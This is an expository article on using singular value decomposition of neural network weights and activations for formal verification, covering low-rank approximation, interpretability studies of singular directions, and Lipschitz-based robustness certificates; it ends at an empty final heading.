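# Singular value decomposition of neural network weights and activations for formal verification

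## What are singular value decomposition and formal verification?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a linear algebra method that splits a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by strength. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement for every input the requirement covers. Alan Turing wrote an early proof of this kind in 1949 for a short program that computes factorials (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Researchers now try to write such proofs for neural networks.

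A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, so networks of the same design differ mostly in their matrices. If a few directions account for most of a matrix's effect, a proof might treat those directions exactly and bound the effect of the rest, making it much shorter. How well this works depends on how quickly the matrix's effect shrinks from one direction to the next and on what the nonlinear functions do between matrices.

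### Singular values and singular vectors

The SVD of a matrix W is a sum of simple terms:

```
W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ
```

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0 are the singular values. The right singular vectors v₁, …, vᵣ are the input directions, and the left singular vectors u₁, …, uᵣ are the output directions. The vectors in each set have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Every real matrix has such a decomposition.

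To multiply a vector x by W, one can take the dot product of x with each vᵢ, scale the result by σᵢ, and add that amount of uᵢ to the output. The vᵢ are perpendicular to each other, as are the uᵢ, so each term depends on a different component of x and changes a different component of the output.

The number of terms, r, is the rank of W. Each term σuvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so its output is always a multiple of u.

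The singular values of a matrix W give two measures of its size. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁. It is the most that W can stretch any vector, because the squared length of Wx is the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)², which cannot exceed σ₁² times the squared length of x. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with a hundred singular values all equal to 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The spectral norm is usually the more relevant of the two for worst-case guarantees.

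A two-by-two matrix is enough to show all of this:

```
W = |  2   2 |
    |  1  -1 |
```

The product WᵀW has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), and its eigenvalues are 8 and 2. The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues.

| Term | Singular value | Input direction v | Output direction u | The term as a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | rows (2, 2) and (0, 0) |
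| 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) |

W stretches the diagonal direction, where both coordinates rise together, by a factor of 2.83, and the opposite diagonal by a factor of 1.41. The squared entries of W add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, 8 + 2.

### The best low-rank approximation

The rank-k approximation of a matrix keeps the k largest terms of the sum and drops the others. The error term is the original matrix minus this approximation.

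To approximate a matrix by one of rank k, compute its singular value decomposition, set all but the k largest multipliers (the singular values) to zero, and multiply the factors back together. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved that no other rank-k matrix is closer to the original. They were working on a problem in psychology, where a table of many people's scores on many tests was supposed to come from a few underlying factors. They measured closeness by the sum of squared differences between entries, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference. For their solution, this sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The solution is unique unless the smallest singular value kept equals the largest one dropped.

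The same truncation is also the best rank-k approximation in spectral norm, as the tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains. The first k + 1 input directions of W span a space of k + 1 dimensions, so any matrix B of rank k must send some unit vector x in that space to zero. Then (W − B)x = Wx, which has length at least σₖ₊₁ because W stretches every vector in that space by at least that factor. The error of B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁, which is the error of the truncation.

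For the small matrix, the rank-one approximation has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and the error term has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The approximation accounts for 80% of the squared Frobenius norm (8 of 10). The error term still has spectral norm 1.41, half that of W, so for some inputs the error is half as large as the largest output W can produce from an input of the same norm. "Variance explained" therefore tends to make a low-rank approximation look better than it is when the goal is a guarantee.

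The best approximation under the theorem may still be a bad one. If a matrix has a hundred singular values, all equal to 1, then dropping fifty of them leaves an error with spectral norm 1, as large as that of the original matrix.

### The parts of a network

The most common nonlinear function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) multiplies by a matrix, applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each coordinate in the middle is a neuron. With W as the first matrix and the single row (1, −1) as the second, one gets a complete small network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

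```
f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
```

For example, f(1, 1) = 4 − 0 = 4, while f(1, −1) = 0 − 2 = −2. Without the two ReLUs, the function would be x₁ + 3x₂, which is −4 at (−1, −1), whereas the network's output there is 0.

A neuron in an MLP layer has an input direction, which is its row of the first matrix, and an output direction, which is its column of the second. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* notes that this closely resembles a term of an SVD. Unlike a neuron, however, an SVD term has no nonlinear function between its two directions. Singular directions are also always perpendicular to one another. The MLP layers of transformers usually have about four times as many neurons as input dimensions, so their neurons' directions cannot all be perpendicular. In the small network, the two rows of W happen to be perpendicular, so each singular direction of W drives exactly one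 neuron, but this is rare in trained layers.

Most of the additional vocabulary needed for transformers, the networks behind current language models, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each position in the text. Every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

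Attention heads move information between positions. Write hᵢ for the residual stream at position i, as a row vector. A head with matrices Q, K, V and O does the following:

1. It computes a score hᵢQKᵀhⱼᵀ/√d for each position j that position i may look at, where d is the width of the head.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total (the softmax function). Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.
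3. It adds to position i the weighted average of the vectors hⱼVO.

The product QKᵀ, together with any matrices that feed into it, is called the QK circuit and determines where the head attends. The product VO, extended in the same way, is called the OV circuit and determines what the head copies from there. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the model predicts the token with the highest logit.

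SVD suits these products because they often have low rank by construction. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers. The model has 64 possible tokens and vectors of width 32. Its matrix of attention scores between every pair of tokens is 64 × 64, but it factors through 32 dimensions, so its rank is at most 32 regardless of training.

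### Activation covariance and principal components

SVD also applies to a layer's activations, which are the values the layer produces. Unlike the weights discussed so far, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input.

Run N inputs through the network and record a layer's activations as the N rows of a matrix. Subtract the average row from every row, and let A be the result. The activation covariance is C = AᵀA/N, whose entries are the variances of the coordinates and the covariances between them. (Some authors divide by N − 1, which changes the sizes slightly and the directions not at all.) Now write the SVD of A with singular values sᵢ and right singular vectors qᵢ. The left singular vectors cancel in the product AᵀA, which leaves

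```
C = (s₁²/N) q₁q₁ᵀ + (s₂²/N) q₂q₂ᵀ + …
```

The vectors qᵢ are therefore the eigenvectors of C, also called the principal components. The variance of the activations along qᵢ is sᵢ²/N. Eckart and Young had already noted the link between their decomposition and the principal axes of a correlation matrix.

The directions in which the data vary most can differ from the directions that the weights stretch most. Suppose the small network receives four inputs: (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Their average is zero, and the matrix with these rows has singular values 2 and 1. The first principal component is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 2²/4 = 1, and the second is (0.71, 0.71), with variance 1²/4 = 1/4. So the inputs vary most in the direction that W stretches least. Multiplying by W turns the four points into (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which have variance 2 along both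 axes. The two directions therefore contribute equally to the variance before the ReLUs, although W alone would suggest that (0.71, 0.71) dominates and the inputs alone would suggest (0.71, −0.71).

Principal components also depend on which inputs went into the matrix and on what its rows represent. Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, computes the covariance of a network's weights over the steps of training. The mathematics is the same as for activations, but the resulting components describe how the weights moved during training and do not directly describe how activations vary between inputs.

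### What a proof about a network states

A specification is the precise statement to prove. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) define it using a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the statement is that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. Albarghouthi writes the same statement as a precondition and a postcondition, as is traditional in program verification. One of his examples is for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and recommending the one with the lowest score. The specification requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own is fast.

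Nobody can formally specify everything they want from a network. A factorial program is correct if it matches the definition of a factorial, but there is no formal definition of "contains a cat" against which to check an image classifier. That is why people train networks for such tasks. Researchers instead verify properties they can state formally. They most often study local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance ε of a given input to receive the same label.

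A verification method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. A sound method is complete if it always reaches a verdict and never reports a violation that isn't there. For example, take all inputs to the small network whose coordinates both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, tracks the range of each quantity separately. The first ReLU gives a value between 2 and 6 and the second a value between 0 and 1, so f lies between 1 and 6. This bound is sound but loose, since the reachable set (the outputs these inputs can produce) runs from 2 to 6. An output of 1 would need x₁ to be 0.5 for the first ReLU and 1.5 for the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic therefore proves the specification f(x) ≥ 0.5 but cannot decide f(x) ≥ 1.5, which is true. The specification f(x) ≥ 2.5 is false, and the point (0.5, 0.5), with output 2, is a counterexample.

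A complete method would settle any question of this kind by splitting the problem into cases. Here, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ elsewhere. Both are linear and at least 2 on the square. But the number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange that reachability is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Practical tools therefore combine bounds that are quick to compute with selective case-splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition that compares these tools on shared benchmarks, using standard file formats for networks and specifications.

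A proof of local robustness covers only one small neighbourhood of inputs, so a proof about one handwritten 7 implies nothing about the next one. Gross and colleagues aim at global performance instead. They seek a lower bound b on the network's average score over a whole distribution of inputs. If the score is accuracy, b = 0 always holds but is vacuous, meaning too weak to be useful. Running the network on every input gives the best possible b but takes the most computation, and the interesting proofs lie between these two extremes.

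### Why not simply test?

Testing on samples can miss rare failures. For example, the claim that f(x) ≥ −1.9 whenever both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 is false, because f(1, −1) = −2. But the inputs that violate it fill only 1/1,200 of the square, near one corner. A thousand test points drawn uniformly at random would all miss that region about 43% of the time, while an adversary who looks for the corner will find it immediately.

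Testing works much better for average accuracy. A few thousand random samples give a quite precise estimate of an average with high probability, so anyone who proposes a laborious proof of the same number should justify it. One reason is that a proof gives certainty rather than high probability. Another is that a short proof has to use some fact about how the network works, which a test score doesn't provide.

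Checking every possible input would count as proof, where it is possible. The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which this was feasible. With twenty numbers the estimate rises to 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many, so they cannot all be checked one by one.

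### Where SVD comes in

Given a specification, SVD can help to bound the network's behaviour. The prover computes with the few largest terms of a matrix and bounds the worst-case error from dropping the rest. In the small network, dropping the second term of W changes the values entering the ReLUs by at most 1.41 times the length of the input. Gross and colleagues apply similar low-rank approximations to two matrices of their transformer to shorten the proof of its accuracy.

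SVD can also help with writing the specification. Albarghouthi is among those who think this is harder than verification, because someone has to decide which properties are worth verifying. Most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and how a network labels them does not matter. Principal components give a compact description of where activations fall for a chosen set of inputs, and a verifier could use that region as the set X. The proof would not cover inputs whose activations fall outside that region.

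## What do singular vectors reveal about trained weights?

Anyone who plans to keep a few singular directions of a weight matrix and bound the rest needs to know which directions training produced, and it helps to know what those directions do. The singular values can partly identify the directions that training produced, because the singular values of an untrained matrix follow a known distribution.

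### The random baseline

A network's weights start out as random numbers. Take an m × n matrix, with m at most n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. As the matrix grows, its singular values settle into the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which lies between two edges:

```
lower edge = s√n (1 − √(m/n))
upper edge = s√n (1 + √(m/n))
```

In a transformer of width 768, the first matrix of an MLP layer is typically 768 × 3,072. With s = 0.02, its singular values start between about 0.55 and 1.66. The singular values of a 768 × 768 matrix with the same kind of entries lie between 0 and 1.11.

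Low-rank matrices approximate random matrices poorly. In the rectangular example, dropping only the smallest term of the SVD leaves an error whose spectral norm is a third of the matrix's. In the square example, dropping half the terms leaves an error with about 40% of the matrix's norm.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared this baseline with three trained language models: Google's BERT, the 410-million-parameter version of the open model Pythia, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices of the attention layers had singular values well above the upper edge, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the random spectrum.

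To test whether a singular direction is related to the data, one can compute the largest dot product between its right singular vector and any principal component of the layer's input activations. In one MLP matrix of BERT, directions with singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix scored above 0.5, whereas a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically score about 0.12. Scores were much lower for singular values inside that range. A singular value outside the range is therefore decent evidence that training shaped that direction to fit the data.

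A singular value inside the range is much weaker evidence of the opposite. Random-matrix theory predicts that if training adds a rank-one term of strength 5 to the 768 × 3,072 matrix above, an outlier will appear near 5.15, but a term weaker than about 0.78 will produce no outlier. Networks can also depend on matrices that look random. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one in a "lazy" regime that keeps the weights very close to their random starting values. The lazy network reached 44% accuracy on a ten-class task, compared with 53% for the ordinary one. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values barely affected the ordinary network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy. The lazy network's later layers had apparently learned to use small details of an essentially random signal.

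### Small singular values

In a rectangular matrix, all singular values start well above zero, so a value below the lower edge means that training has weakened that direction relative to the others. A small value in a square matrix is unremarkable because many start near zero. Staats and colleagues found values below the lower edge in several MLP matrices, and the corresponding directions also overlapped with principal components of the activations. In Pythia's checkpoints, directions with large singular values began to overlap with these components within the first 1,000 updates, but those with the smallest values did so only late in training.

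To test whether these directions matter, the researchers sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured Pythia's perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text). Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing middle groups did.

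Staats and colleagues found that the effect of removing BERT's smallest singular values depends on whether it is done before or after fine-tuning (further training), in this case on a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the values first and then fine-tuned, but it dropped steeply when they fine-tuned first. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are dispensable. The researchers also suggest that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, but they didn't test this directly, and answering yes/no questions is very different from alignment.

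Truncating a weight matrix can remove something the network depends on, even when the error term is small. The spectral norm of the error still correctly bounds the change to that one matrix, but the network built from truncated matrices may behave quite differently from the original. A proof about the original network therefore has to propagate the error through to the output.

### Reading a direction as a list of words

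Many matrices in a transformer write into the residual stream. One cannot tell what an output singular vector of such a matrix is for from its entries alone, but one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score, and look at the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has four words, with unembedding vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0.9, 0.1), red (0, 1) and blue (0.1, 0.9). The direction (1, 0) gives cat a score of 1, dog 0.9 and the colours 0.1 or less, so it can be interpreted as "animals". Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a term of the SVD leaves the term unchanged, so the lowest-scoring tokens are worth checking too. Which singular vector is the input direction depends on the author's convention. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, treats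 activations as rows, so the left singular vector is the direction a head reads and the right one is the direction it writes.

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) credits Beren Millidge and Sid Black with showing in 2022 that such lists often form recognisable clusters. Millidge and Black worked mostly with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model, and decomposed its OV circuits and MLP matrices. In the later layers, they judged roughly 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors to be highly interpretable. One head had clusters about reading, writing and social media. Deleting a single direction from the weights changed the scores of related tokens more than those of unrelated ones. However, they found the model's final output surprisingly hard to change, because many layers did similar processing.

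Readers raised several objections in the discussion that followed:

- An SVD returns at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix. If a network packs more concepts than that into a layer, by letting their directions overlap, the SVD can't list them all.
- An SVD of a table of word counts per document also produces readable topics. A readable list may therefore reflect which words occur together and reveal little about how the network computes.
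- When two singular values are nearly equal, tiny changes to the matrix mix their singular vectors. The authors replied that the values in the head they had plotted were reasonably well separated.
- Nobody had measured how much of the model's performance these directions explained.

There is also now evidence that the method depends on depth. Manvi and Tajreen added singular directions to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, and compared the resulting changes in the logits with the changes that the unembedding matrix predicts. For MLP directions in the first six layers the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07. In the last layer it was about 0.91. Later layers transform whatever an early layer writes, so an early direction's word list says almost nothing about its effect on the output. (They computed their directions from blocks of columns instead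 of whole matrices, but the later processing would affect either kind.)

### Directions inside an attention head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied how much singular directions explain. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and gave each direction a multiplier between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the multipliers, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions and another for keeping directions. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced the part that a multiplier removed with the corresponding value from a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers still received realistic inputs.

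They tested this on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the answer is Jerry. The other two tasks are choosing a number greater than an earlier one and choosing the right gendered pronoun. The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, and is 0 when they are identical.

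| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is impressive, but the greater-than result is much less so. An exact-match score of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the impact as minimal. All three masks are also task-specific, so a direction that one mask removes may be essential for another task.

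Ahmad and colleagues examined head 9.6, which earlier research had linked to the indirect object task. Its 7th singular direction separates people from actions, with average activations of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words. The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, its activation was 5.22 on the first "Kevin" and 2.07 on the second. The first direction, which has the largest singular value, mainly detects the start of the text. Its activation was 20 to 25 times larger on the first token than on later ones.

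The strongest direction fairly often seems to do something generic. Davis Brown, who applied SVD to image classifiers, reported that the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In VGG-16, it tended to pick up a fur-like texture shared by many classes. In GPT-2 Small, the directions that the masks selected reproduced the model's behaviour better than those with the largest singular values. Ordinary text may rarely use a direction that the matrix stretches strongly, or may use it for something unrelated to the task.

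The evidence that singular directions play a causal role is strongest in the pronoun task, where scaling particular directions flipped the model's choice every time. Elsewhere, the authors acknowledge having no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's real subroutines.

### Directions in MLP layers

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to MLP matrices. They treat each term of the SVD as a "detector-effector unit", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and the other determines the unit's output. They report identifying the dominant pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network.

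Even if working with singular directions is fast, they may not be the right units here. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, while a singular direction usually mixes many neurons. Individual neurons are a serious alternative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

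Manvi and Tajreen argue that a whole-matrix SVD is the wrong decomposition for another reason. They split the columns of each Gemma matrix into blocks and decomposed each block separately. They then scored each direction by the share of the layer's output along it on real text, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 6, the block directions scored 0.107 on average, compared with 0.016 for the whole-matrix directions.

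The average shares, 0.016 for the whole-matrix directions and 0.107 for the block directions, don't show that the ordinary SVD captures less of the output overall. With the default settings, the researchers compared 36 directions of each kind. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100% and their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. An average of 0.016 means that together they account for about 58% of the output. The block directions don't have to be perpendicular. Their shares add up to about 390% (36 × 0.107), which is possible only because the directions overlap and the same part of the output is counted several times.

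### When singular vectors match features

Interpretability researchers often assume that networks represent each concept, or feature, as a direction, and that an activation is a sum of the features present. It isn't obvious why singular vectors should align with these feature directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this question for QK circuits in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

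The first experiment used a toy model with known features. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has to reconstruct them. Its attention head also learns to attend when one particular feature is present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, the singular vectors matched all 20 pairs, and the singular values were larger for more important pairs.

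They also proved a theorem about the single-pair case. Put the possible query features in the columns of a matrix X and the possible key features in the columns of Y. If the head should respond only to x₁ and y₁ together, then the best QK matrix has rank one, with singular vectors proportional to

```
(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁   and   (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁
```

If the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix and the singular vectors are exactly x₁ and y₁. Otherwise they can differ. For example, if the only query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart, the formula gives the direction (0.87, −0.5). This direction is perpendicular to x₂, so the head can respond to x₁ without responding to x₂. But it is also 30° away from x₁, so the singular vector is not the feature itself.

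A second theorem bounds the misalignment when the features are only approximately even. Unevenness is the spectral norm of (D/N)XXᵀ − I, where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions. With an unevenness of 0.05 on both the query and key sides, the singular vectors are within about 15° of the features. Above about 0.11, the bound is vacuous. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness of GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in, and got values between 10 and 55. So the theorem doesn't explain any alignment there may be in GPT-2 Small.

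The paper responds with an experiment in which the toy model's features were frozen at various levels of unevenness up to 50 and the head was trained. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, which the paper treats as good alignment. However, a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41°, and in ten dimensions even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes.

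The evidence from real models is indirect, since nobody has a list of their true features. A head's attention score for a query vector r and a key vector s is a sum over singular directions:

```
score = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …
```

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the attention score. Franco and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task by comparing each attended token's score with the average score of the other tokens. In the relevant heads of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the difference. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values don't explain it. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values.

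This is good evidence that singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but it doesn't show that the other terms are negligible. The count stops once the chosen terms reach the total, so the remaining terms can still be large if they cancel each other out.

### Two ways alignment can fail

Singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, even when the features a matrix uses are not. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two equally strong mechanisms, x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ, where x₁ and x₂ are unit vectors 60° apart. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is a singular vector of this matrix. The first singular vector lies halfway between them, with singular value 1.5, and the second is perpendicular to the first, with singular value 0.5.

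Franco and colleagues found that this problem partly resolves itself in their toy model, because the features that the head uses become perpendicular during training. The model's reconstruction task encourages this by penalising interference between features. The problem remains when a head has to handle more feature pairs than it has dimensions. In those runs, the least important pairs all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. How features are divided among the many heads of a real model is an open question.

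The other problem is that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns these vectors by 22.5°. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same change turns them by only 0.6°. Wedin's theorem, which Franco and colleagues use in their proof, bounds the sine of the angle by the size of the change divided by the gap between singular values. When two singular values are equal, the matrix does not determine a unique pair of singular vectors for them. In the four-word example, a matrix that copies both dimensions with equal strength has (1, 0) and (0, 1) as valid singular vectors, which can be interpreted as animals and colours. But (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are equally valid, and (0.71, 0.71) gives all four words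 the same score.

This affects interpretation more than proofs. The error of a rank-k approximation is the (k+1)-th singular value, regardless of how the singular vectors within the retained part are rotated, so a proof may not need to distinguish the individual directions.

### Learned decompositions

SVD requires perpendicular directions, but another method might not. Parameter decomposition methods learn components that add up to the original weights and can overlap. Such a method could in principle return x₁x₁ᵀ and x₂x₂ᵀ in the example above. Linsefors and Sharkey (2026) aim to explain how a network's parameters and nonlinear functions compute together, which little previous research has done.

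Many different sums of components give the same matrix, though, so a learned decomposition needs a further criterion, such as using as few components as possible on each input. It also loses the SVD's guarantee of minimal truncation error, so dropping a more meaningful component can leave a larger error. In the example, dropping x₂x₂ᵀ leaves an error with spectral norm 1, while dropping the second SVD term leaves an error of 0.5.

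### Using a direction in a proof

Interpreting a singular vector gives a hypothesis about what the network does. The evidence comes from word lists and averages over selected prompts, so the network could still do something else on some inputs. A proof can nevertheless use the hypothesis to decide which terms to calculate exactly, as Gross and colleagues did with a nearly rank-one QK circuit.

Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an attention head scores one token higher than another for every input in some set. She believes that a single singular term is responsible, and calculates that this term always makes the first token's score at least 6 higher. If the sum of the other terms has a spectral norm of 0.5 and no query or key vector is longer than 2, those terms can change each score by at most 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. They can therefore change the difference between the scores by at most 4,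 which leaves the first token's score at least 2 higher.

The bound of 0.5 has to hold for every dropped direction, including any that ordinary text doesn't use. If one of them had singular value 3, the bound on the difference would grow from 4 to 24 and the proof would fail, unless the researcher could also show that the allowed inputs barely use that direction. The calculation doesn't depend on what she calls the retained term, so misreading the head could not have led her to prove a false preference. If she had misread it and kept a term that favoured the right token by only 1, she would have failed to prove the preference.

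## How do singular values limit how far the output can move?

The calculation for the attention head bounded how much a few dropped terms could change one score. A robustness proof needs a similar bound on how far a whole network's output can move when its input moves by a distance d. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that the output never moves by more than L times d. A proof can use any upper bound on L, and the largest singular values of the weight matrices give one with little computation.

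### The product of spectral norms

Take two inputs to a network that multiplies by W₁, applies ReLU and multiplies by W₂. Multiplying by W₁ leaves them at most ‖W₁‖ times as far apart as before, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. Adding a constant vector shifts both by the same amount. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it can't increase the distance, and W₂ increases it by a factor of at most ‖W₂‖. Therefore

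```
L ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖
```

and every further layer adds one factor. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state this bound for any activation function that never stretches distances, which includes tanh and sigmoid, and trace it back to earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, so each GeLU layer adds that factor too.

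In the small network, W has spectral norm √8 and the row (1, −1) has norm √2, so the bound is √8 · √2 = 4. Checking each pattern of active neurons gives the true constant, because the network is linear wherever the pattern stays the same.

| Active neurons | The function there | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ + 3x₂ | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| First only | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| Second only | −x₁ + x₂ | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
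| Neither | 0 | 0 |

So L = √10, and the network attains it where both neurons are active. For example, moving the input from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0.3), a distance of 0.316, raises the output from 2 to 3. The product bound is about 26% higher than L.

The spectral norm σ₁ of a weight matrix W is easy to estimate with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW to turn it towards the right singular vector for σ₁. Scaman and Virmaux extended this to convolution layers, whose full matrices can be too large to write down. They used the fact that WᵀWx is the gradient of half the squared length of Wx. Automatic differentiation can compute this gradient without the matrix. Power iteration approaches σ₁ from below, so a strict proof must allow for the remaining error.

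### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose a classifier gives class i the highest score at some input, with a margin m over the runner-up. The difference between two scores is the dot product of the output with a vector that has 1 in one position, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2. If the input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most Lε, so the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·Lε. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

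```
ε = m / (√2 L)
```

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this rule in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The rule also holds with an upper bound in place of L, but the radius is then smaller.

Treat the two neurons of the small network as the scores of two classes, A = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This classifier has Lipschitz constant √8. At (1, 1) the scores are 4 and 0, so the rule gives a certified radius of 4/(√2·√8) = 1. Bounding the difference A − B directly gives a larger radius. This difference is the original network f, which has Lipschitz constant √10, so it stays positive at every point less than 4/√10 ≈ 1.26 from (1, 1). This radius is exact, because both classes score 0.8 at (0.6, −0.2), which is 4/√10 away. The general rule gives a smaller radius because it covers the worst case, in which the output moves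 its full distance in exactly the direction that closes the gap.

For realistic networks, the plain product is often so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product of 4.5 million for a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With that product, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0000016, whereas changing one pixel by a single grey level moves the image by about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

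### Why the product is loose

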